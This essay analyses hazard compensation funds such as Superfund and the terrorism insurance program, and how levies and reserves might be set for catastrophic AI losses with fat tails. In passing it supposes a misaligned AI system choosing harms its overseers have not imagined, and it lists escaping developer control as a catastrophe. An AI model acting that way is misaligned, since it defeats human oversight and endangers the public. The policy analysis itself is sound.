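# Hazard compensation funds and their limits for catastrophic AI risk

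## How hazard funds work and what they assume

A hazard fund collects a compulsory charge from a dangerous industry and uses the money to clean up or compensate for the harm the industry does. The United States has one for oil spills, one for contaminated land and one for coal miners with lung disease. Its cover for nuclear accidents, which reactor owners pay for in layers, is similar. The main argument for such funds is that a company may make its profit and go bankrupt years before anyone discovers that it poisoned a well. Without a fund, the neighbors or taxpayers would then have to pay.

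Frazier (2024), in *Building an AI Superfund*, applied the same idea to advanced AI. He suggested that if AI drives a rise in cyberattacks, the developers of the models should pay part of what governments spend on recovery. He modeled this on a Vermont climate law that bills very large greenhouse gas emitters after the damage is done. The original Superfund, an older American program for contaminated land, also collects money in advance. It clearly shows most of the parts that any hazard fund needs.

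### Who pays, who claims and who pays it back

Congress created Superfund in 1980, after the discovery of badly contaminated sites such as Love Canal in New York and Times Beach in Missouri. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs it.

Hazard funds raise money through charges called levies, and Superfund has two. Makers and importers of 42 listed chemicals pay by the ton, according to IRS guidance (2022). The rates run from $0.44 for potassium hydroxide to $9.74 for acetylene and several others. The other levy is a per-barrel charge on crude oil and imported petroleum products, which is 18 cents for 2026 according to the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026).

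Neither base measures danger, so a careful plant and a careless one pay the same $9.74 on a ton of acetylene. The levy therefore does nothing about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the cost. The levy also matches harm only loosely, because petroleum brings in more than half of the tax, but the fund generally cannot pay to clean up petroleum, which Congress left to other laws.

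Levies can also lapse. The original Superfund taxes expired at the end of 1995 and were not renewed for a quarter of a century, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025). Congress reinstated the chemical tax in 2021, at double the old rates, and the petroleum tax in 2022. The chemical tax now runs until December 31, 2031, according to EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026). The petroleum tax has no expiry date and rises with inflation, but ten senators have put their names to a bill to end it, the U.S. Senate's *Pay Less at the Pump Act of 2026* (2026).

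The chemical industry also wants its own tax repealed. The American Chemistry Council's *Why the Superfund Excise Tax on Chemicals Should Be Repealed* (2026) argues that its members' facilities make up a very small share of current sites, and that the members already pay directly to clean those up. This is a fair objection to the tax as a punishment, but a weaker one if the tax is an insurance premium, as some of its supporters describe it. Somebody has to pay for the sites that bankrupt firms left behind, and ordinary taxpayers have even less connection to those sites than surviving chemical companies do.

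A payment starts with a trigger. Superfund's is the release of a hazardous substance, or the threat of one. EPA keeps a National Priorities List of the worst sites, currently 1,343 of them, and the usual claimant on the fund is EPA itself, which spends the money on investigating and cleaning up. Private claims are narrow. A company that obeys a cleanup order and then proves it was not liable can get its money back. A neighbor who has fallen ill cannot claim for her illness and has to sue the polluter under ordinary law. (Other hazard funds do pay people. The coal levy supports sick miners.)

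So far this describes a tax and a budget. What makes Superfund more than that is the law of liability attached to it, which lets the government go after the culprit. EPA's *Superfund Liability* sets out the rules:

- Liability is strict, meaning that a party is legally responsible for the harm without proof of carelessness. Following industry standards is no defense.
- It is joint and several. Where nobody can separate the harm that several parties did, the government may collect the whole bill from any one of them.
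- It is retroactive, and reaches acts from before 1980.

The rules apply to current owners and operators of a site, those who owned or ran it when the dumping happened, the firms whose waste went there, and the haulers who chose the site. The few defenses are an act of God, an act of war, or the conduct of a third party with whom the defendant had no contract. The government does not have to show that a particular defendant's waste leaked. According to EPA, it is enough that waste of the same type was found at the site.

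With these powers, EPA can order a polluter to clean up a site, or pay for the cleanup from the fund and sue the polluter for the money later. It often settles, and has collected more than $8.8 billion from polluters in settlement accounts, each reserved for a named site. EPA says it aims to save tax money for sites where no liable party can pay. The levy is meant to cover the orphan share, which is the part of a bill that belongs to a bankrupt, unknown or unreachable party.

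Strict liability does not fully deter a judgment-proof firm, one that cannot pay the full damages a court could order, because the firm will never pay the damages beyond its means. EPA may settle for less with a polluter that discloses its finances and shows that paying its full share would ruin its basic business. Some hazard regimes, including oil and nuclear law, go further and set a liability cap in advance, which is the most that a responsible party must pay for one event, however large the damage.

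Many schemes guard against the fund running out with a backstop, a government promise to pay losses above the amount that firms and insurers cover. Superfund never had quite this guarantee. When its taxes lapsed in 1995, Congress voted each year to add more general revenue, and ordinary taxpayers came to carry most of the fund's annual budget. The 2022 law also lets the fund borrow from the Treasury until the end of 2031, but it must repay the loans in full with interest, so borrowing only delays the industry's payments. Receipts from the restored levy have since replaced some of the general revenue. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* records a 47 percent cut in Superfund's regular appropriation for 2026, to $282.8 million, with tax receipts now funding programs that the appropriation used to cover.

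### One year in the account

All of this fits in one line of arithmetic:

next balance = balance + levy + recoveries + interest − claims

A hypothetical fund opens the year with $1,000 million. The industry pays a levy of 20 cents on each of the 500 million barrels it sells, which raises $100 million. Lawsuits against polluters bring in $30 million, and the opening balance earns 4 percent, or $40 million. After paying $120 million in claims, the fund closes the year at $1,050 million. The table compares this fund with Superfund's real figures for fiscal 2025, from the White House's *Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the agency's chapter of the federal budget.

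| $ million | Invented fund | Superfund, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | 1,000 | 11,049 |
| + Levy | 100 | 1,556 |
| + Recoveries and settlements | 30 | 334 |
| + Interest | 40 | 489 |
| + Other income | 0 | 112 |
| − Claims and running costs | 120 | 2,172 |
| Closing balance | 1,050 | 11,368 |

Superfund grew that year only because of interest, without which it would have paid out $170 million more than it took in. Only about $3.3 billion of the closing balance was available for new work. Another $3.7 billion or so sat in settlement accounts tied to particular sites, and EPA had committed about $4.4 billion to work it had not yet paid for.

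If a single $5 billion accident replaced the $120 million of claims in the invented fund, the balance would fall to minus $3,830 million. If the fund could borrow at the same 4 percent, it would owe $153 million a year in interest, while the levy and recoveries together would bring in $130 million. The debt would therefore grow even with no further claims, unless the levy rose steeply or somebody outside the fund paid.

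### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The first year in that example went well because the numbers were favorable. Those numbers depend on five assumptions, and Superfund meets each one at least roughly.

1. Past losses can guide the levy. A loss history, the record of past accidents and what they cost, tells a legislature about how much to collect. Congress used its own record loosely when it simply doubled the 1995 chemical rates. But the record exists, and so do the sites: engineers can survey a contaminated field before anyone commits money to it.

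2. One event does not dwarf the reserve. Wiggin and Dana's *The Liability Scheme*, a law firm's guide, gives an average of about $30 million for a cleanup that EPA initiated in the 1990s. Among the jobs EPA singles out for 2025, the most expensive is a radiation site in Camden, New Jersey, at $39.1 million for the year. Against a balance in the billions, even several bad sites at once are bearable.

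3. Someone solvent stands behind the fund. For Superfund this means the polluters that are still in business and, after them, the US Treasury.

4. Investigators can tie the harm to the industry, and to particular firms within it. Buried waste is physical evidence, and the law asks for little more than a match of type. For AI, Frazier concedes that tracing a meaningful fraction of cyberattacks to advances in the technology is "a big assumption", and his scheme needs it before it can send anyone a bill.

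5. Money or cleanup repairs the harm. This is only partly true even of land. At some sites EPA leaves waste in the ground and comes back every five years to check on it.

A fund can survive losing one of its supports. Superfund lost its levy in 1995 but kept operating because the Treasury funded it. It is much less clear that a fund could survive losing several supports at once, which could realistically happen with AI. How many fail depends heavily on the amount of damage the fund has to cover.

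### How large is a catastrophe?

Lawmakers have started to define "catastrophic" with numerical thresholds. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These laws cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, so their thresholds determine what a developer must assess and disclose but do not trigger any payments.

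California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or escape the control of its developer or user. New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions*, uses the same two numbers. That law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

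The model liability bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, sets a higher threshold for deaths and injuries than California's but counts more kinds of harm. It starts at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill counts harm per event or over any 12 months, and the 12-month window matters more than the choice between 50 deaths and 100. Ten thousand AI-run thefts of $200,000 each in a year would total $2 billion and pass the institute's threshold, but they would count under California's only if they all arose from a single incident.

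$1 billion is a low threshold for judging what a fund can bear, though, since Superfund's taxes raise that much in under eight months. The definitions also have no upper limit, so a $1 billion cyberattack and the death of most of humanity both qualify as "catastrophic". Splitting AI losses into three sizes is more useful for questions about money.

Ordinary losses run up to about $1 billion and include cases such as an AI agent deleting a company's records or a model helping a gang defraud pensioners. Developers, their customers and their insurers can plausibly pay for these losses, and there will be enough of them to build up a loss history. A few will count as catastrophic under California law, because an accident that kills 60 people meets the state's definition and might still cost far less than $1 billion. The size categories here reflect what it would take to pay for a loss, not how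 much it matters.

Disaster-sized losses run from billions to hundreds of billions of dollars. An AI-run attack that shut down a region's power grid for weeks could cause losses on this scale. Past industrial disasters have reached this range and offer precedents, including some in which costs far exceeded what the law or insurance had provided for. Most of the debate about an AI fund concerns losses of this size.

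Civilization-scale losses are those that would destroy or permanently disable much of human society, such as a pandemic engineered with an AI system's help or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. No treasury, insurer or court could be counted on to survive and settle the claims. The boundary between these and disaster-sized losses is blurry, and a loss of several trillion dollars would be hard to place in either class. But for the most extreme losses, a larger reserve would not help, because no solvent payer would remain and the damage could not be repaired.

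## Setting a levy without a loss history

Before an AI fund could pay for any loss, someone would have to set the levy. Levies for oil or chemicals can be based on decades of accidents. AI has had many small incidents, but so far nothing like the disasters a fund would mainly exist to pay for.

### How a record becomes a price

The hypothetical fund in the last section charged 20 cents a barrel. Suppose its managers reached that figure by looking back over ten years, in which 40 spills cost an average of $20 million each. They would use a standard insurance formula:

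levy = frequency × average loss + margin for uncertainty

Four spills a year at $20 million each cost $80 million. The managers add a margin of $20 million, in case they have underestimated the risk or have bad luck, and spread the $100 million over 500 million barrels.

The margin can be fairly small because 40 spills is a decent sample. If spills arrive independently and at a steady rate, the standard error of the estimated frequency is √(4/10), or about 0.6 a year. The true rate is probably between 2.7 and 5.3 spills a year, and a 25 percent margin covers most of that range.

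Suppose an AI-run cyberattack would cost $100 billion, but none has happened in five years. The same formula gives an estimated frequency of 0/5, or zero, and there are no losses to average. The standard error is also zero, so anyone who trusted the formula would feel certain that the right levy was zero.

### Five years without a disaster

If attacks happen at a steady average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). This falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a rough upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, on the yearly frequency of something that has not happened in n years.

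For five years the limit is 3/5, or 0.6 a year, so the record rules out only attacks more frequent than about one every 20 months. Any levy from zero to $60 billion a year would be consistent with it. Ruling out an annual frequency above 1 percent would take 300 years without an attack.

Even this gives the data too much weight, because the rule assumes that the risk stayed the same throughout. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, task length grows eightfold in a year, and a clean record from several years ago describes systems that hardly anyone still uses.

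A legislature cannot wait 300 years, so it would have to start from a judgment and adjust it as evidence came in. Bayesian statistics gives a way to do this. One common method describes the starting judgment, called the prior, with a gamma distribution, which has two settings, a and b. They work as if someone had already watched for b years and counted a events, so the starting estimate is a/b. After n more years with k events, the estimate becomes

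(a + k) / (b + n)

With a = 1 and b = 100, the starting estimate is 1 percent a year. Five years without a loss lower it to 1/105, or 0.95 percent. For a $100 billion loss, the levy before any margin falls from $1 billion to $952 million a year, so it still depends almost entirely on the starting estimate.

The table shows what happens to people who start from different priors.

| Prior (a, b) | Starting frequency | After five clean years | After one event in five years | Levy on a $100 billion loss after five clean years |
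|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10 | 10% | 6.7% | 13.3% | $6.7 billion |
| 1, 100 | 1% | 0.95% | 1.9% | $952 million |
| 1, 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.20% | $100 million |

The highest levy starts at 100 times the lowest and is still 67 times the lowest after five years. An estimate that starts at 1 percent would take a century without an attack to fall by half.

How firmly people hold the prior also matters. Setting a = 0.1 and b = 10 gives the same initial estimate of 1 percent but holds it much less firmly. One attack within five years would then raise the estimate to 7.3 percent, compared with 1.9 percent under the firmer prior. Two legislators who agree on the levy today could therefore propose levies that differ almost fourfold after the first attack.

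A legislature could still base the levy on evidence such as expert surveys or the prices of catastrophe bonds, which later sections cover. But people who disagreed about the levy would mostly be disagreeing about the prior, and another five or ten years without a catastrophe would not settle that.

### Disasters that nobody has listed

A prior also requires a defined event. The example above assumed that everyone knew which attack they were pricing and that it would cost $100 billion. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argued in *Dark Speculation* that with frontier AI even the list of possible disasters is incomplete, so no one can assign probabilities to the disasters missing from it.

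Their model starts from a compound Poisson process, a common way of describing insurance losses:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate λ, and the process has no memory, so a disaster last month makes another one neither more nor less likely. The losses are independent draws from a single distribution with mean ξ. The expected loss per year is then λ × ξ, which is the levy formula without its margin. (The full version adds slow drift and random noise to the jumps. Mathematicians call this a Lévy process, which has nothing to do with a levy.)

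Carpenter and colleagues then sort catastrophes into three classes:

- Observed events have already happened.
- Imagined events have not happened, but somebody has written them down in enough detail to estimate their cost. One of the paper's examples is a terrorist who uses AI to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in New York subway cars.
- Unimagined events are possible, but nobody has thought of them.

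One proposal aims to identify previously unimagined disasters sooner. An agency would write detailed disaster stories and give each one to a separate group of underwriters, who would estimate its likelihood and cost. The agency would add the results to the figure from the historical record, publish the total and repeat the process with a new story.

The total is an estimate of the risk that people can know about:

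estimated yearly loss = (λ × ξ for observed events) + (λ × ξ for imagined events)

For observed events, λ is the number of events divided by the number of years, and ξ is their average cost. For imagined events, underwriters estimate both numbers using their judgment. Unimagined events contribute nothing because nobody can estimate them.

Suppose the record shows two events in ten years at $3 billion each, or $600 million a year. Underwriters also imagine an attack with a 1 percent yearly chance and a cost of $50 billion, which adds $500 million a year and brings the total to $1.1 billion. An analyst who works only from history, but has a 20 percent chance of thinking of the attack anyway, would on average include $100 million for it and arrive at $700 million. The paper's first lemma gives a general formula for this shortfall, which is $400 million here. The second lemma shows that the analyst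 will also understate how much losses vary.

This result is weaker than it may look, because the lemma measures the shortfall against the paper's own estimate, not the true risk. If the attack's real frequency were 0.01 percent, its true expected cost would be $5 million a year. The underwriters' $500 million would then be far too high, and the analyst who mostly ignored the attack would be closer to the truth. The lemma proves only that leaving out a positive number makes a sum smaller. Whether the number belongs in the sum depends on how good the underwriters are, and the model largely assumes they are good. When it allows for mistakes in their loss estimates, it assumes the mistakes average out to zero.

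To guard against overanxious estimates, the paper proposes keeping the people who write the stories apart from the underwriters who price them, so that the underwriters feel free to call a story implausible. That seems sensible, but it wouldn't correct a fear or blind spot that both groups share.

Some of the other assumptions are doubtful for AI in particular. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new exploit, which violates the no-memory assumption. They also note that a misaligned AI system might prefer the harms its overseers had not imagined, in which case publishing the list could backfire. The average loss must be finite, and comparing variances requires a finite variance too. Neither is guaranteed when losses have a fat tail.

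The procedure is therefore more useful than the proofs, because writing scenarios down gives a legislature something definite to argue about and may suggest ways to prevent some of them. A levy based on those scenarios would still be too low, since it would leave out every disaster that no one had imagined, and no one could estimate the shortfall.

### What insurers estimate for the US Treasury

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set up the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the government shares the largest terrorism losses with insurers. The Treasury collects data from those insurers in a yearly data call, which was voluntary in 2016 and has been compulsory since. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed a similar data call for catastrophic AI risk.

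The 2026 data call went as follows, according to the official notice, the US Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026), and the Treasury's later report to Congress:

1. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office wrote a new attack scenario and announced the data call on March 25.
2. Insurers registered with a private statistical firm, which sent them forms through a secure portal.
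3. Larger insurers worked out what they would owe on the policies that they had in force on the day of the imaginary attack.
4. They divided that total among themselves, their reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and the government.
5. They sent everything back by May 15, and the firm passed combined or anonymous results to the Treasury.

The form for larger insurers in the US Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a detailed scenario in which terrorists seize a fully fueled cargo jet leaving Dulles airport at 11 a.m. on June 10, 2025. They blow it up about 70 meters above Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. The blast equals 10 tons of TNT and hits everything within 500 meters, including eleven data centers and an energy substation. Property damage is 100 percent within 100 meters, 50 percent from 100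 to 300 meters, and 25 percent from 300 to 500 meters. Insurers are to assume that 40 percent of the workers they cover in the area die.

At the same time, the group sets off malware inside a large cloud provider. A quarter of the provider's services return after 18 hours, another quarter after 36 hours, the next after three days and the last after a week. Each insurer has to choose the large provider whose outage would cost it the most.

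Participation in the data call is high among larger insurers, where it matters most. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) estimates that larger domestic insurers accounting for at least 99.7 percent of that group's premiums responded. The figure for small insurers was at least 74.1 percent, but they skip the scenario questions, and the smallest are exempt from the data call. Filling in the full form takes a larger insurer about 90 hours. The essay by Carpenter and colleagues puts spending on the whole program, including the data call, at $4 million to $7 million a year.

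The insurers' estimates for Ashburn total about $14.6 billion, nearly nine-tenths of it from cyber losses. The previous year's scenario, in Newark, New Jersey, totaled about $1.5 billion. Carpenter and colleagues cite a much larger scenario, a modeled attack on nuclear power plants with a large release of radioactive material, in which total losses exceeded $240 billion.

These figures are useful for the second term in the levy formula but not for the first, frequency, because insurers could enter only amounts of money on the scenario page, not probabilities. Before any margin, the levy for the Ashburn attack would be $146 million a year at a frequency of 1 in 100 years and $14.6 million at 1 in 1,000, and the insurers' answers give no basis for choosing between the two.

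The Federal Insurance Office does publish some frequencies, which it gets from a cyber risk model. Its staff built artificial portfolios from insurers' cyber data and ran them through the model 10,000 times. For 23 small insurers facing a ransomware attack on an email provider, the model gave losses of $51.6 million in a 1-in-20 year and more than $1.7 billion in a 1-in-1,000 year. Those odds depend on the model builders' assumptions. The insurers supplied the policies but did not estimate how likely the attack was.

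This undercuts one argument for an AI version. Carpenter and colleagues write that the discipline of underwriting would play down the least plausible catastrophes and so calm exaggerated fears. That might be true of the procedure in *Dark Speculation*, where underwriters estimate a probability. In the existing exercise, an insurer that finds a scenario absurd has nowhere to record that view and has to cost the scenario like any other.

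An AI data call could easily add the missing box. The answers would also be judgments, but a few hundred from professionals who price risk would make a better prior than one official's guess, and the spread between them would show how uncertain the estimates are.

A harder problem is that insurers report only what their own policies would pay. The Treasury tells them to leave out legal liability, which is a large part of what an AI fund would exist to cover. An insurer whose policies exclude AI losses could truthfully report that an AI disaster would cost it nothing.

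The terrorism program shows that an industry can charge for a risk without a good estimate of its frequency. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers, excluding captives (which companies set up to insure themselves), earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025. That was between 1 and 2 percent of their premiums in the types of insurance the program covers. The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, so two decades of premiums have roughly matched the losses from one attack of that size. Insurers will sell at this price while the government shares the largest losses, but nobody can say whether it is the right price.

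### How insurers have responded to AI

Insurers have a checklist of nine criteria for deciding whether they can cover a risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published it in 1982. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry think tank, applied the criteria to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and found that it raised problems under nearly all of them.

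| Criterion | Assessment for generative AI |
|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Hard to judge without systematic testing of the systems |
| Maximum possible loss | Faulty or malicious AI-written code could disrupt many services at once |
| Average loss | Potentially high, with little history to calculate it from |
| Loss frequency | Hard to estimate now, but there should be enough losses in the medium term |
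| Information asymmetry | Insurers struggle to check which risks a customer runs and how it manages them |
| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty pushes prices up, which hurts smaller businesses |
| Acceptable coverage limits | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Consistency with public policy | Harmful or biased output may make some cover unacceptable to policymakers |
| Legal permissibility | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

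In a shorter summary, the Geneva Association (2026) identifies maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the worst problems. The association acknowledges that its ratings are subjective, and they concern business use of generative AI in general. Most of the losses it considers are ordinary, such as a copyright claim or a wrong medical diagnosis, which probably explains why it is not very worried about how often losses occur.

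Four cases in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, show the problem with relying on the average. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over something its chatbot told a customer. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake of its executives. Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI search summaries, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The average of the first three is about $45 million, counting the Google claim as if it had succeeded. Adding the fourth raises the average to about $409 million, so a price based on the average the day before the settlement would have been too low by a factor of nine.

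Many insurers have responded by preparing to stop covering AI-related damage. CSIS cites a report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for these exclusions in 2026. The Insurance Services Office, which also collects the terrorism data for the Treasury, wrote a standard exclusion for general liability policies that took effect on January 1.

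The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to refuse any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under wording this broad, a business could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleges that AI was used.

Insurers don't have to apply an exclusion once it is approved, however. AIG has secured one and says it has no current plans to use it. A few specialist insurers are instead selling explicit AI cover, but according to CSIS their limits top out at $25 million to $50 million per customer, which is enough for many ordinary losses but would cover a negligible share of the losses from a disaster.

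Insurers exclude risks that they think are large, but also risks that they merely cannot price, so the exclusions should not be read as a forecast of large losses. Exclusions may even prolong the difficulty of pricing, because insurers learn what losses cost by paying claims and will learn little about losses they have stopped covering.

### What near misses can add

Some people dispute that the record is so empty. Airliners rarely crash, but pilots and controllers report many near misses, and investigators learn from them. Trout and colleagues, a group that includes people from insurers, brokers and AI companies, recommend a similar approach for AI, with a shared industry database of incidents, compulsory disclosure of severe ones, and an anonymous reporting system modeled on the one NASA runs for aviation. They also want insurers to use AI systems' scores on performance tests as "quasi-actuarial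 data" in place of claims that have not yet been made.

There are more AI incidents and lawsuits to count than there used to be. CSIS cites the Stanford AI Index's figure of 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55 percent in a year. It also cites an estimate of about 800 consumer lawsuits over AI against American businesses. The cases are also getting more serious. Trout and colleagues contrast the invented refund policies of 2022 with the wrongful death suits of 2025 and 2026.

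For ordinary losses, this view is probably right. Hundreds of incidents a year are enough to estimate a frequency, provided someone also measures how much people use the systems. A rising count can simply reflect rising use. Business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, so incidents per dollar spent may well have fallen while the total went up. The oil levy avoids this problem by charging per barrel, and an AI levy would need an equivalent unit.

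A count of small incidents adds surprisingly little to an estimate of how often disasters happen. Suppose 400 incidents happen every year, and none of the 2,000 over five years becomes a disaster. By the 3/n rule, the chance that any one incident becomes a disaster is probably below 3/2,000, or 0.15 percent. At 400 incidents a year, that puts the upper limit at 0.6 disasters a year, the same limit that five years without a disaster would give with no incident data. The number of incidents cancels out, so the limit would be the same with 4,000 a year.

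Near misses are more informative when investigators record how far each one got. Suppose an incident becomes a disaster only if it gets past three safeguards. Of the 400 incidents in a year, 20 get past the first safeguard, and one of those gets past the second. Each of these two safeguards let through 5 percent of what reached it. If the third also lets through 5 percent, a disaster should happen about once in 20 years, a far more useful estimate than "less than 0.6 a year".

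However, this result depends entirely on the third safeguard, which only one incident a year reaches. If it shares a weakness with the other two, whatever gets past them may get past it as well. If it fails half the time, the disaster happens every two years on average. There is some reason to worry about this with AI, because many systems are built on the same underlying models. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments. A flaw in one provider's model could defeat safeguards at thousands of companies on the same day, and years of separate small incidents would give little warning of it.

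Small incidents may also be poor evidence about catastrophic risks. Even many reports of chatbots inventing refund policies would not help anyone estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic. Tests of a model's capabilities seem more relevant. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. The announcement was a good reason to raise the prior probability of catastrophic cyberattacks, even though no insurer paid a claim over it. How far to raise it is still a matter of judgment, because tests don't show how often someone will use a model for such attacks.

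Trout and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think ordinary insurance for AI agents could offer coverage limits in the billions of dollars by 2030. They call for separate institutions for biological attacks, infrastructure collapse and loss of control. They also suggest that the Federal Insurance Office commission AI catastrophe scenarios as part of the terrorism program.

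## How large a fund must be when losses have a fat tail

Even if a legislature settled how often to expect an AI catastrophe, it would still have to decide how much money to keep ready for one. The average cost is a poor guide if the worst catastrophes cost thousands of times more than the mildest. Losses like these have a fat tail, meaning that the rare largest events account for much of the expected total.

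### The Pareto distribution

Risk analysts often describe fat-tailed losses with the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

X is the cost of one catastrophe, and m is the smallest loss that counts as one. The tail index α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. If m is $1 billion, as in California's law, and α is 2, one catastrophe in 100 costs more than $10 billion and one in 10,000 costs more than $100 billion. If α is 1.1, those figures become one in 13 and one in 158.

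To find the average, start with m, which every catastrophe costs, and add up the chances of passing each higher level of loss. That sum is the integral of (m/x)^α from m to infinity, which equals m/(α − 1), so

mean = m + m/(α − 1) = αm/(α − 1)

The average catastrophe costs $2 billion at α = 2, $11 billion at α = 1.1 and $101 billion at α = 1.01. At α = 1 or below, the average is infinite. At exactly 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion add as much to the average as those between $1 billion and $10 billion, and every tenfold range above that adds the same amount again. Below 1, each range adds more than the one before.

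Every individual loss is still finite, but the average of recorded losses never stabilizes, because eventually one loss exceeds all the earlier ones combined. The formula from the last section, frequency times average loss, then has no answer.

### What a fixed fund leaves unpaid

Suppose a fund can pay up to F for one catastrophe. The expected unpaid amount is the same integral, started at F instead of m. Dividing it by the mean gives

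share of expected loss above the fund = (1/α)(m/F)^(α−1)

The table applies this to a $15 billion fund, roughly the size of the American nuclear industry's pool, and to a $100 billion fund.

| Tail index α | Average catastrophe | Unpaid with $15 billion | Unpaid with $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 billion | 3% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | $3 billion | 17% | 7% |
| 1.1 | $11 billion | 69% | 57% |

At α = 2, the smaller fund covers nearly all losses. At α = 1.1, a fund almost seven times as large reduces the unpaid share by only 12 percentage points. Reducing that share to 10 percent would require a fund of nearly $4 quintillion, thousands of times the world's total wealth.

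These numbers are illustrations. Nobody knows α for AI, since even the list of possible catastrophes is incomplete, as Carpenter and colleagues argued.

At α = 1.1, the $15 billion fund would pay for about 95 percent of catastrophes in full. The few that exceeded it would account for the entire 69 percent shortfall, so that figure makes the fund look worse than it is. The fund's success depends on whether the legislature wants to cover most catastrophes or most of the damage.

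The first of these goals is much easier to turn into a number. To pay in full for all but a fraction p of catastrophes, the fund needs

F = m(1/p)^(1/α)

To cover 99 catastrophes in 100, a fund needs $10 billion at α = 2, $66 billion at α = 1.1 and $720 billion at α = 0.7. The required size is finite even when the average loss is infinite, but it depends heavily on α.

### How long the fund takes to fill

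Suppose that α is 1.1 and a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance each year. The fair levy, which equals the expected annual loss, is 1 percent of the $11 billion average loss per catastrophe, or $110 million a year. At that rate, a $100 billion fund takes about 900 years to fill.

That also assumes no catastrophe draws on the fund in the meantime. Over 900 years there would be about nine, with a combined expected cost of roughly $100 billion, which is everything the levy would have raised. If one struck after ten years, the fund would hold $1.1 billion, and 90% of catastrophes cost more than that.

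A fund fills much faster if it earns interest. At 4 percent above inflation it would fill in about 92 years, and at 1 percent it would take about 230. But the chance of at least one catastrophe in those 92 years is about 60 percent.

Any fund that charges a fair price for rare events fills slowly, so the fat tail only partly explains the delay. At α = 2, the fair levy is $20 million a year, and a $15 billion fund would take 750 years to fill without interest.

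A legislature could fill a $100 billion fund in ten years by charging developers $10 billion a year, about 90 times the fair levy and more than six times what Superfund's taxes raised in fiscal 2025. Developers could reasonably object that they were paying for centuries of risk in advance. That is a good reason to collect some of the money after an accident, but this only works if the firms can still pay.

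### Tail indices of other disasters

Analysts estimate α from the largest losses on record. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, describe a standard method, the Hill estimator. It takes the k largest losses, divides each by the smallest of them, and adds up the natural logarithms of the results:

α ≈ k / Σ ln(Xⱼ/Xₖ)

For five hypothetical losses of $1 billion, $2 billion, $3 billion, $5 billion and $40 billion, the logarithms add up to 7.09, so α is 5/7.09, or 0.71, and the fitted distribution has an infinite average. Removing only the $40 billion loss raises α to 4/3.40, or 1.18, and brings the average below $7 billion.

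The estimate of α improves slowly with more data, because its standard error is roughly α/√k for k catastrophes. If 100 catastrophes gave an estimate of 1.1, the plausible range would still run from about 0.9 to 1.3. The average loss would be infinite at the low end of that range and a little over $4 billion at the high end.

Other industries do have enough large losses to attempt an estimate.

| Losses | Estimated tail index | Source |
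|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 | Chen and Wang |
| Some wind disasters | About 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Fighting wildfires in Alberta | About 0.85 | Chen and Wang |
| Banks' operational losses, by business line | 0.7 to 1.2 | Chen and Wang |
| Nuclear accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | Chen and Wang |

Chen and Wang gathered these figures from other studies to show that infinite means are common, so the list favors low values. They also mention that the default indices for most major damage insurance in a Swiss solvency test lie between 1 and 2. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) adds deaths in major earthquakes and pandemics to the list, but cautions that nobody can be sure a real dataset came from a model with an infinite mean.

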